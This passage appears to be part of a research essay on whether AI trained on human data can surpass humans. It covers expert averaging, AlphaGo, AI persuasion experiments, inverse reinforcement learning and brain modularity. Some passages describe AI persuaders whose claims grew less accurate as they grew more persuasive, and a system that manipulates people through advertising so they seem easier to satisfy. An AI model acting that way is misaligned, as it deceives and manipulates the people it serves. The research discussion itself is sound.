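Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied these effects in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by simulating experts who wrote about fictional people and places. In one experiment, each expert had 20% of the facts right, and the experts' errors were independent. A language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the correct answer, while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones. When the model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, it was right only about as often as a single expert.

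Real people often share misconceptions, but they also tend to write about what they know. Take a lawyer who answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical questions correctly, and a doctor who does the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each is right 60% of the time. If both write equally often about both subjects, an exact imitator of their combined writings is also right 60% of the time. But if each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the imitator is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time, so it beats both without any change in temperature. This is consistent with the proof about averages, which assumes that everyone contributes equally in every situation.

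If the lawyer wrote 80% of the medical text and the doctor 80% of the legal text, the imitator's accuracy would fall to 42%. Cunningham's more realistic example is a language model that tends to answer questions about insects as an entomologist would, but may also answer questions about astrology as an astrologer would. On subjects such as conspiracy theories, the people who write most may be the least accurate.

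In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on the writing of enough simulated experts became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided that they wrote mostly about what they knew. The more strictly the experts kept to their own subjects, the better the model did.

A system can also estimate from the record who the experts are. *REALM* (2026) describes a method that needs to know who gave each answer but not which answers are right. It assumes that each person gives either the best answer or a random guess, and that people with more expertise give the best answer more often. For example, if two experts each guess at random on 10% of questions with ten possible answers, they will agree about 83% of the time. Someone who always guesses will agree with anybody only 10% of the time. Agreement therefore shows who the experts are, although people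 who share a misconception would also look like experts.

### Answers that nobody had

Cunningham distinguishes several meanings of "superhuman". An AI's error might be smaller than people's average error, the error of their average answer, or the error of the best single person. The most demanding standard is to beat the best person on each question. He argues that averaging and specialisation can easily meet every standard except the last, because they select or combine answers that people already give. To meet the last one, a system has to answer questions that nobody could.

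His model includes a case of this, which we can picture as a machine with three switches and a dial. Each switch raises the reading by a fixed amount when it is up and lowers it by the same amount when it is down. Ann has seen a reading of 8 with every switch up and 4 with only the second switch down. Ben has also seen the 8, and 6 with only the third switch down. Neither can work out the reading with both switches down. An imitator that has learned from both records can, because lowering the second switch takes 4 off the reading and lowering the third takes off 2, which leaves 2.

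This works because Ann and Ben recorded only what they saw. If they had also written down guesses about every other setting, Cunningham expects the imitator would learn an average of their beliefs. It would then do worse than Ann on the settings she had seen and worse than Ben on the settings he had seen. The imitator also needs the right assumption about how the switches' effects combine. If it assumed the effects multiply, for example, it would predict a reading of 3.

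Abreu and colleagues tested a language model's ability to join facts in this way. A question might ask for the capital of the country where someone was born, with one expert knowing the country of birth and another knowing its capital. The model answered only 34% of such questions correctly, although it knew almost all the separate facts. Simple shortcuts, such as choosing a name that often appears in similar facts, would have scored 20%. Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, because this splits a question that no single expert can answer into two that different experts can answer.

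An imitator might also find a pattern in people's records that those people had missed. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical observations by people who don't know that the planets move in cycles. The model could discover the cycles if it had better priors, meaning better assumptions about what patterns to expect before seeing the data. Its answers would then depend on how a request was worded. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it would give the answer a person of the time would give, but if asked to complete the sentence "On 16 June Venus was observed to be", it would give the true position. When Cunningham wrote this in 2023, he had no clear example of a language model that had outperformed people because of better priors.

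### Predicting text and writing it

Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that human ability sets no upper limit on a system trained to predict human text, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a writer with a computer can easily choose two large primes, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the primes. A model that processes this text from left to right gets the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict the primes, which may be practically impossible.

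More ordinary text can be hard to predict for the same reason. Scientists write down the results of their experiments, but predicting those results requires some knowledge of how the world works. Many writers also spent days on passages that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per word.

Yudkowsky concludes that the task on which developers train these models is harder than being a human. The earlier objection that a training task does not determine what the training produces also applies here. As one commenter pointed out, people would benefit greatly from predicting lottery numbers, but that doesn't enable them to. A system with limited resources will improve where improvement takes few resources. Copying the process that produces a person's systematic errors may be the easiest way to predict them, and trying to predict random errors may never be worthwhile.

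Yudkowsky replied that he was only rejecting the claim that imitation can't make a system smarter than the people whose text it imitates. The commenter agreed that this claim is wrong but still thought parts of the argument were invalid. The objection seems right about the prime-number example, which shows that training would keep rewarding a model for abilities beyond the writers' own, but not that the model would acquire them. That depends on its design, its data and the computation available.

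A model that acquires such an ability may still not use it to do better than people. It may be able to answer an exam question correctly and still predict a student's mistake, like the actress who performs your errors. As in the Venus example, someone has to get the model to answer as it would if it were not predicting a person.

### More attempts and feedback

Developers can also let an imitator try many times. If it solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of attempts, 20 independent attempts have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one correct solution. But if the system has no way to identify a correct solution, it has to pick one of the 20 at random, and it will still be right only 10% of the time. If the correct solution comes up more often than any other, the system can choose the most common one. Otherwise it needs a test, such as running a computer program to see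 whether it works.

People can sometimes serve as the test, because they often recognise good work that they couldn't produce themselves. Cunningham cites a language model that learned to write summaries from human ratings. Readers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, although the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters valued. Rating is also human behaviour, so the model still learned by observing people, but more from how they judged summaries than from how they wrote them.

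The game of Go gives the clearest comparison between learning from human examples and learning from feedback on results. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) explains how Google's AI company DeepMind trained the program AlphaGo. A neural network first learned to predict the moves of human experts. A copy of this network then played against itself, with a reward of +1 for each win and −1 for each loss. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn more reward. During a game, AlphaGo also searched through possible sequences of moves. In March 2016, it defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

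AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started with only the rules and played against itself. Its neural network guided a search that usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The network then learned from the results, which made the next search stronger. According to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0 after three days of training.

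The two programs also differed in design, so this score does not show how much the human games had limited AlphaGo. But AlphaGo Zero does show that a program can surpass people at Go without observing them. It improved because it received the result of each game, so it is poor support for the broad view that improvement follows from observation.

Go is also unusually suited to this method because it has exact rules and a definite winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself without harming anyone. A system learning to comfort the bereaved or negotiate a peace treaty cannot practise this way. Human examples may be much more valuable in these cases, because a system that starts from them makes fewer harmful mistakes while it learns from results.

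### Persuasion in 2026

Persuasion has no fixed rules, but researchers can measure how much a conversation changes someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares leading language models with several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and rated their agreement again. The table gives the effects in points, relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

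| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

Much of the AI's lead came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write about 54 words. The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and gave debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written. The limited AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with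 them. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed minds more.

At human speed, the AI was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. This is impressive for a system that learned from writers of every level of ability, and specialisation may help explain it. Its advantage over the debaters seems to have come from producing more material in the same time rather than from better arguments.

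In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so the results may not apply to a friend's advice or a speech.

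This study can't show how much of the AI's skill came from observing people. The models learned from human text, but their developers then gave them post-training, which often includes feedback. The researchers' instructions also drew on feedback. They told the AI to concentrate on providing information because that strategy had worked best in an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In that study, conversations with this instruction shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

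The 2025 study also compared copying with feedback more directly, using two of Meta's open Llama models. In one condition, the researchers trained the models to copy 9,000 of the most persuasive AI conversations from a previous experiment. This raised their persuasiveness by only 0.26 points, which could easily have been chance. In another, they used about 56,000 conversations to train a separate model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised persuasiveness by 2.32 points.

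The comparison somewhat favours the feedback method, which had more conversations to learn from and used more computation for each reply. The copied conversations came from AI systems, so the experiment did not test what a model could learn from skilled human persuaders. The researchers had also selected these conversations by their results, so even the copying condition used some feedback. Copying may have helped so little because a conversation can succeed when the listener is easy to persuade. Copying the whole conversation doesn't teach a model which replies helped persuade the listener, whereas a model trained to predict changes of mind can learn this by comparing successful and unsuccessful conversations.

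Feedback added less to the leading commercial models, about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies to the same message may have been too alike to offer much choice. They also found that when their training and prompting methods made the AI more persuasive, its claims became less accurate. The feedback model scored replies by how far they would change someone's mind, regardless of whether they were true.

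## Can observation show what would count as an improvement?

The rules of chess and Go supply a standard for improvement, and the researchers in the persuasion experiments chose to measure changes of mind. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is often unclear what to reward in tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A defender of the broad view could let somebody state a standard for each task, but that standard would not come from observation. To get a standard from the record of what people did, an AI could try to stay as close as possible to their behaviour or work out what they were trying to achieve.

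### When the closest copy always fails

Staying close to human behaviour can go badly wrong when an AI can't copy people exactly. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the person. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time.

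To see why, suppose the robot succeeds (slowly) with probability q and otherwise fails. The person never succeeds slowly, so the two do the same thing only when both fail. If their trials are independent, this happens with probability 0.05(1 − q), which is highest when q = 0. Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ r ln(r/h)

where r is the robot's probability of each outcome and h is the person's. Because h is 0 for a slow success, any chance of one makes D infinite. A robot that always fails has a D of ln(1/0.05), or about 3.

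Christiano also mentions how hard it is to tell the robot from the human. The result on this measure depends on the judge. A judge who sees a single trial and has to say "robot" or "human" can be right 97.5% of the time whether the robot always fails or fails in only 5% of trials. So constant failure is among the best strategies by this measure, but not the only one.

We would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, even though the person never does. An AI has to know that the person cares more about the tower than speed to prefer this. Christiano concludes that developers may have to make the AI maximise something, such as a rating of how well it carries out the intended behaviour, or a goal it infers from what people do.

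### Inferring what people want

Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to infer a reward function from behaviour. A reward function scores each outcome by how much an agent wants it. An AI with this function can look for better ways to get what people want, including ways nobody has tried. According to Rawat and Rust, Google used 110 million trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, such as less traffic, fewer hills or better scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

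Economists use similar methods. One team used the choices of Danish car buyers, who faced one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, to estimate what those buyers wanted. The team calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Denmark had hardly varied its car tax, so the team could not have learned this from past behaviour without assumptions about what buyers were trying to achieve.

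It is hard to tell from observation what would count as an improvement, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes functions that give every outcome the same reward. For example, if no outcome matters more than another to a driver, any route she takes is optimal.

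Many researchers assume instead that people choose noisily, with the probability of an action proportional to e^Q, where Q is the value of the action to them. Under this assumption, a constant reward can't explain clear habits, but another uninformative reward can. For someone who orders tea with probability 2/3 and coffee with probability 1/3, set the rewards to ln(2/3) and ln(1/3). Since e^(ln p) = p, the formula returns exactly the observed probabilities. Rawat and Rust show that the reward r = ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, fits any policy perfectly, even when actions have later consequences. Using this reward amounts to assuming that people want to do whatever they usually do. An AI that maximised it in a single choice would always order tea, like the chess program that always played the most common move.

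Observers can avoid this by assuming they know the reward for one action in each situation. If coffee is worth 0, tea must be worth ln 2, or about 0.69. But if the assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly and may predict wrongly when conditions change.

For example, suppose a woman takes bus 1 to the market every day. She may value being at the market at 10 and riding bus 1 at 0, or the reverse. Both accounts explain her habit. If the city sends bus 1 to the harbour and bus 2 to the market, she should switch to bus 2 on the first account and stay on bus 1 on the second. In this case, observing her after the change helps us tell which account is right. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, for agents who choose noisily in the way described, observations in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to an added constant.

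### A man who keeps losing at chess

All these methods assume that people are good at getting what they want, apart from random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without knowing how rational that person is.

They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, p(R) = π. They then suppose that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have never arisen, so further observation would add nothing. The observer still has to divide π into p and R, but any R is compatible with π, because the planner could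 be a rule that produces π whatever the person wants.

A man loses to his sister at chess every Sunday. He looks two moves ahead, takes any piece she leaves undefended and falls into deeper traps. At least four explanations fit every move he makes or would make.

| What he wants | How he chooses a move | What would count as an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Looks two moves ahead and picks the move that seems best for winning | Winning more often |
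| To lose | Looks two moves ahead and picks the move that seems worst for losing | Losing more often |
| Nothing | Follows a built-in rule for each position | Nothing, since all results are equal |
| To play exactly these moves | Picks the move he wants most | Nothing, since he already plays perfectly |

The first two accounts predict the same moves because their differences cancel out. A position worth +5 to a man who wants to win is worth −5 to a man who wants to lose, so a planner that picks the highest number in the first case chooses the same move as one that picks the lowest in the second. On either account, he takes his sister's queen when she leaves it undefended.

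Watching him away from the board doesn't settle whether he wants to win. If he buys chess books and swears when he loses, most people will conclude that he does. But a man who wanted to lose and was consistently bad at pursuing his aims might also buy the books. This explanation sounds absurd only because we assume that people have some ability to get what they want.

An AI that acts on his behalf could therefore do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, the difference between the best achievable result and the actual one. Whatever policy an AI follows, its regret is at least half the maximum under some reward function. Suppose one option is worth +1 and another −1, but the AI doesn't know which is which. If it simply picks one, its regret may be 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected regret to 1, and no other policy does better in the worst case.

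### Looking inside

Knowing how someone reaches a decision might help show what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. Her call fits two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want Bob's money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold the tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them.

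If we could see that her decision depended on her cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we could see this only if we knew which parts of her brain represent the cards, Bob's manner and her chance of winning. Seeing how she plays when she knows Bob's hand would also help, though Armstrong and Mindermann note that we already make many assumptions when we interpret people this way.

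Armstrong gives a simpler case in which even complete knowledge of the mechanism is not enough to determine what an agent wants. The agent presses one button until someone presses a switch, and then it presses a different button. The switch may have forced the agent to act against its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. It may instead have freed the agent from a constraint or changed what it enjoys. The agent's full program is only a few lines long, and it fits all three descriptions.

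An AI can change the people it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that concludes people like a product because manipulative advertisements made them buy it. If an AI counts such changes as evidence of what people wanted, it may appear to serve them better by making them easier to satisfy.

### Why simplicity does not choose the right account

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward function. They argue that the simplest pair would not be the account most people would accept.

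Any program that outputs both p and R can be made to output the policy by adding an instruction to apply p to R. So the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair that produces it. Adding a few instructions to the policy's program gives an account such as "he follows this policy and wants nothing" or "he wants to follow exactly this policy". These uninformative accounts are therefore always close to the simplest possible.

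Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any reasonable account is considerably more complex, because it has to distinguish people's mistakes from what they want. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account would have to specify how much of each price reflected what the person wanted and how much came from this bias.

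This part of the argument is weaker and is presented as a conjecture. The shortest way to produce someone's behaviour might be to simulate their wants and limitations. For example, a program that tries to win at chess by looking two moves ahead is far shorter than a list of moves for every position. The built-in rule would then probably contain the same two-move search, and adding "he wants nothing" would not make it simpler. Similarly, physicists could treat the entire history of the universe as a single law, yet a preference for simplicity seems to serve them well.

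But we still can't use simplicity to determine whether the man wants to win or lose. A program that picks the lowest number is about as short as one that picks the highest, and reversing the sign of every reward adds almost nothing to a program's length. Simplicity therefore can't be the standard of improvement, since what improves his play under one explanation makes it worse under the other.

### Modest assumptions about rationality

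One reply is to assume that people do better than chance at getting what they want. The chess player would beat someone who moved at random, so he does better than chance if he wants to win and worse if he wants to lose. The assumption therefore rules out that he wants to lose. It also rules out that he wants nothing, because then no result would be better than any other. A commenter on Armstrong's post made the same point with the example of a man who picks up a knife in his kitchen and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself.

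This still leaves the possibility that the man wants to play exactly the moves he plays. Another commenter suggested excluding it by also requiring the reward function to be simple. "Win the game" is much shorter than a rule that specifies the desired move in every position. However, the commenter noticed that this method tends to pick out simple goals that people pursue only as a means to something else. "Capture pieces" is also short and would explain many of the man's moves, but an AI that maximised captures might play even worse than he does.

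*reward learning summary* includes a related proposal to favour planners that would achieve a lot if given a random reward function. A planner that always does the opposite of what it should would score badly, and one that follows the same policy whatever its reward function would score no better than average. But a perfectly rational planner would score best, so this preference by itself would encourage an AI to treat every mistake as something the person wanted.

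Armstrong replied to the commenters that it's easy to rule out any particular bad reward function, but that a great many others remain. He thought that ruling out enough of them would amount to writing the right one by hand. One commenter doubted this and suggested that a large set of examples and a few simple requirements might be enough, but nobody in the exchange tested the idea. Another participant warned that even a mild assumption, such as that people do better than chance at getting what they want, can be false. If people are unknowingly making a terrible future more likely than random actions would, an AI that makes this assumption may infer that they want that future.

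The necessary assumption is sometimes uncontroversial. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed the server wants to win the game. This assumption let the researchers infer how servers believed the direction of a serve affected their chances. An AI that assumed the chess player wants to win could identify and correct his mistakes, but its standard would come from our knowledge of chess and of people, not from the record of his moves.

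An AI that only copies him doesn't need such an assumption, because it can work with his policy alone. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a similar distinction. When we treat someone as having preferences, we may be trying to satisfy those preferences rather than predict what the person will do.

### Asking people and learning from what they say

The simplest way to find out whether the man wants to win is to ask him. His answer is another piece of behaviour, and a man who was always bad at pursuing his aims might say the opposite of what he meant. But to use his answer, we need only the modest assumption that people usually understand questions about their aims and answer them fairly honestly. Written records contain many such answers, along with comments on mistakes, such as "I should have seen that" or the question marks chess writers put after bad moves. An AI could learn from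 this text to recognise what people regard as a mistake, even if the moves alone did not show it.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. They take this as evidence that people share assumptions that observation alone can't supply. The most practical answer to their argument is probably to have the AI learn from language, which gives it access to judgements based on these assumptions. But developers still have to decide that the AI should treat those judgements as a guide to what people want, not just as more text to reproduce.

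Such judgements are also inconsistent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about risky bets, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect what people say about their own values. These problems are probably minor for a chess game, where almost everybody would accept the man's answer, but they are more serious for questions such as how much of a career someone should give up to care for a parent.

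### Comparisons

Another approach is to show people two courses of action and ask which is better. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such methods alongside inverse reinforcement learning, which it calls ill-posed because many reward functions explain the same behaviour.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares what an observer with unlimited data could learn from demonstrations and comparisons. If people choose noisily, comparisons also show how strong their preferences are. Under the usual formula, the difference in value between two options is ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the share of times a person chooses the better one. A share of 73% implies a difference of about 1, and a share of 95% a difference of about 2.9.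 Comparisons without noise are less informative. If someone always prefers £10 to £5 and £5 to nothing, we don't know whether she would prefer a certain £5 to a 50% chance of £10.

Skalse and colleagues also show that much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. An AI can choose the right bus for the passenger without determining whether she values the ride or the market, as long as the buses keep their routes, because bus 1 is right either way. For most of the data sources they study, including noisy comparisons and demonstrations by people who choose noisily, every reward function that fits the data leads to an optimal policy in the same environment.

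This guarantee can disappear when the environment changes. Suppose a fishing trip is worth 5 on average to someone when sun and rain are equally likely. Sunny trips might be worth 10 and rainy ones 0, or the reverse. If the weather becomes sunny 90% of the time, the average value is 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards depend on what happens next, such differences can leave the value of actions in the new environment almost completely undetermined. More direct comparisons, such as between a sunny trip and a rainy one, would resolve the ambiguity in this example.

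Their results assume that the observer has the right model of how people make choices, so they don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. They do show that an AI with a suitable model could often choose well without knowing exactly what people want.

### People who are still learning

Recent work tries to replace the assumption that people choose almost perfectly with a more realistic one. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer people's biases from their behaviour by modelling what they pay attention to. This may explain mistakes that random noise can't, but the model of attention is also an assumption about how people plan.

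*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who watches someone discover what they like, such as a film viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. The paper first assumes only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then do well by recommending whatever the viewer chose the evening before. After the first evening, the observer only repeats the viewer's own mistakes, one evening late. If the viewer loses 10 units of enjoyment through exploration and no single choice can lose more than 1, the recommendations lose at most 11.

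However, no method can guarantee that the observer will learn such a viewer's full reward function. If the viewer settles on thrillers, the observer can infer that thrillers are the best choice, but not whether comedies are nearly as good or unbearable. The observer can learn these differences if the viewer gradually learns the true value of each genre and keeps choosing with some randomness. The proportions of past choices are then enough for an increasingly accurate estimate.

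In both cases, the observer can rely on the viewer because the viewer receives the rewards and eventually learns from them. The standard comes from the viewer's own experience, and an observer who trusts it can do only about as well as the viewer eventually does. These results don't cover the man who loses every Sunday and never improves. They also don't cover many choices that people make only once, such as whom to marry, because people can't learn from repeated attempts at them.

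All this work also assumes that a person has a single reward function. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that if people do not consist of a planner and a reward function, there is no true way to divide their behaviour into the two, though some ways may be more useful than others. Someone who wants to stop smoking and also wants a cigarette may not have a single standard for an AI to find.

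## Is the brain modular in the way the objection needs?

If the mind consists of modules, we can easily explain how someone can want to stop smoking and also want a cigarette, because different parts of her brain produce the two desires. According to the modular objection, which relies on the same view of the mind, an AI could model such parts without coming under their control.

The objection works only if an observer can tell the parts of the brain apart and engineers can model one part without modelling everything else. Engineers must also be able to run that model, or read its output, without producing the effect that the part normally has on a person's behaviour. Whether the brain allows this depends partly on what "module" means, and researchers use the word in several senses.

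### Encapsulated input systems

The philosopher Jerry Fodor popularised the word in a 1983 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he listed nine features that modules tend to have, such as speed, automatic operation and characteristic ways of breaking down. He considered encapsulation the most important. An encapsulated system cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind.

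The Müller-Lyer illusion is the standard example. Two lines have the same length, but one ends in arrowheads that point outwards and the other in arrowheads that point inwards. They look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. She knows that they are equal, but her visual system can't use that knowledge. She can still act on that knowledge, for instance by trusting her ruler when she cuts two boards to the same length. So people can sometimes register a module's output without acting on it. According to the objection, an AI would do roughly the same.

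But Fodor thought that only the systems for perception and language were modular. He excluded the central systems, which settle what a person believes and does, because anything she knows may be relevant to a belief, and an encapsulated system could not draw on all of it. A tourist haggling over a carpet, for example, may use what she knows about wool, the seller's rent and the time of her flight home. She also has to judge how well a conclusion fits with everything else she believes, which an encapsulated system could not do either.

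Fodor was pessimistic about the study of thought. He argued that science progresses when it finds parts that behave much the same in isolation as they do within the whole system, and that central systems have no such parts. The objection needs these parts. If Fodor is right, an AI could model the module that makes the lines look unequal, but the motives and decisions that the objection is about would not divide into separate parts.

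Even perception may be less encapsulated than he thought. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes, and no obvious specialised system handles both. Adults in Western cultures are more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than others, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. This suggests that childhood experience shapes the visual system, so an AI that modelled "the human module" from Western data would be wrong about other people. These differences don't show that adults can think the illusion away.

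### Specialised mechanisms throughout the mind

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby extend modularity to reasoning, choice and emotion. The anthropologist Dan Sperber named this view "massive modularity", and his paper *In defense of massive modularity* (2001) calls it an "extremist thesis". Defenders of the view also changed the definition of a module. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) defines a module as any mechanism that evolved to perform a particular function, whether or not it is fast, automatic or encapsulated. Researchers have proposed many modules in this sense, including ones for fear, disgust, jealousy and recognising kin.

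Unlike Fodor's view, this one therefore includes the modules for motives that the objection needs. The main argument for it is that specialised tools work better. *Modularity and Buzzy* compares a toaster with a blowtorch. The toaster browns bread evenly because its design assumes the size and shape of a slice. Natural selection should likewise have favoured separate mechanisms for finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators. Critics reply that a few general-purpose mechanisms with a library of specialised programs might have done just as well.

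There is little direct evidence of modules for higher thought. Some researchers have proposed a module for reasoning about social exchange, which would help people notice when others cheat. But people who have trouble with such reasoning also have other social impairments, so the ability doesn't seem to fail on its own. People who do well on one kind of reasoning task also tend to do well on others, which suggests a common mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that separate modules with some shared components could also explain this.

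That reply defends massive modularity but makes it less useful to the objection. If modules can share components and draw on information from across the mind, a model of someone's jealousy might have to include her memory, her recognition of faces and her beliefs about where her partner was last night. Having a specialised function doesn't make a mechanism easy to model separately. Barrett and Kurzban themselves think it unhelpful to ask whether a system is modular, and prefer to ask what it computes.

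### Clusters in a network

Network scientists define modules by their connections. In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) describes them as subsystems whose elements connect strongly to one another and weakly to the rest. For example, if six neurons form two groups of three, with every neuron connected to both others in its group and one more connection joining the groups, six of the seven connections lie inside a group. If the seven connections were placed at random, on average fewer than half would lie inside a group.

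Salatiello also gives a formal definition for machine learning. A system with input x is modular if its output can be written as

f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, m_M(x))

where each m is the output of one module and φ combines these outputs. The equation alone excludes nothing, because any system fits it if we count the whole system as one module and let φ pass its output on. What gives the definition content is the further description of typical modules as specialised, largely autonomous and in contact with one another only when necessary.

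Brain networks show this kind of clustering, and it could help an observer. A cluster with few outside connections has few inputs to record, so it should be easier to model separately. But a map of the connections doesn't show what a cluster does. A single link between two clusters may also carry the signal that determines everything one of them does.

### Damage, surgery and reuse

The best evidence for specialised parts comes from brain damage. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces but remain otherwise cognitively normal. Others lose all colour vision, or can no longer see motion or use complex grammar. Such losses are hard to explain unless these abilities depend on at least partly separate mechanisms. However, the clearest examples concern perception and language, where Fodor expected modules, rather than wants or decisions.

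Scans of healthy people also show specialisation. Researchers locate the language network by comparing how the brain responds to speech versus other sounds, or to sentences versus lists of words. A stronger response to speech shows that an area helps process speech, though it may have other functions too.

Split-brain patients are a more dramatic case. Surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of their brains, so one half may act on information that the other lacks. Kurzban claims that natural separations in normal brains are exactly analogous. He supports this with an experiment in which people chose from four identical pairs of tights. They tended to pick the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by the tights' colour or texture. On his account, the modules that produced these explanations had little access to the modules that made the choice.

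The experiment shows that people can be wrong about why they did something, but not that their brains are divided in the way surgery divides them. There is some reason to doubt that they are, because the two halves of a normal brain exchange a great deal of information, and it takes an operation to stop them.

Neural reuse, the brain's use of the same tissue for different tasks, is evidence against strict separation. The fusiform face area, which many researchers took to be dedicated to faces, also responds to cars and birds. Broca's area, once known as a centre for producing speech, also plays a part in recognising actions and imagining movements. This counts against the idea that each module has its own patch of brain, but less against functional modules, since one computer chip can run a spreadsheet and a chess program without mixing them up. Still, it means that an AI with a recording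 of Broca's area doesn't have a recording of a language module.

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* goes further and argues that learning produces all significant mental abilities. In its main experimental example, researchers rewired young ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. This tissue developed features typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening for the echoes process these sounds largely with cortex that normally handles vision.

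These findings are good evidence that much of the cortex can learn several functions. They don't rule out specialised parts, because a part can become specialised by learning, and specialised areas usually end up in the same places in different people. It matters little to the objection whether a module is innate or learned, as long as it is separate. The universal-learner view also treats a few things as innate, including the reward system.

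### Learning and steering

Steve Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, centres his account of the brain on the division between learning and reward. According to an essay in Asterisk, he divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains mostly fixed rules that supply drives and reflexes and determine what the learning subsystem is rewarded for.

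The steering subsystem can't represent most of what people care about. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires may feel ashamed, but no innate circuit represents the concept of a scientist. Byrnes suggests that circuits he calls Thought Assessors solve this problem. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem from activity in the learning subsystem. It starts with input from many neurons and keeps the connections that improve its predictions.

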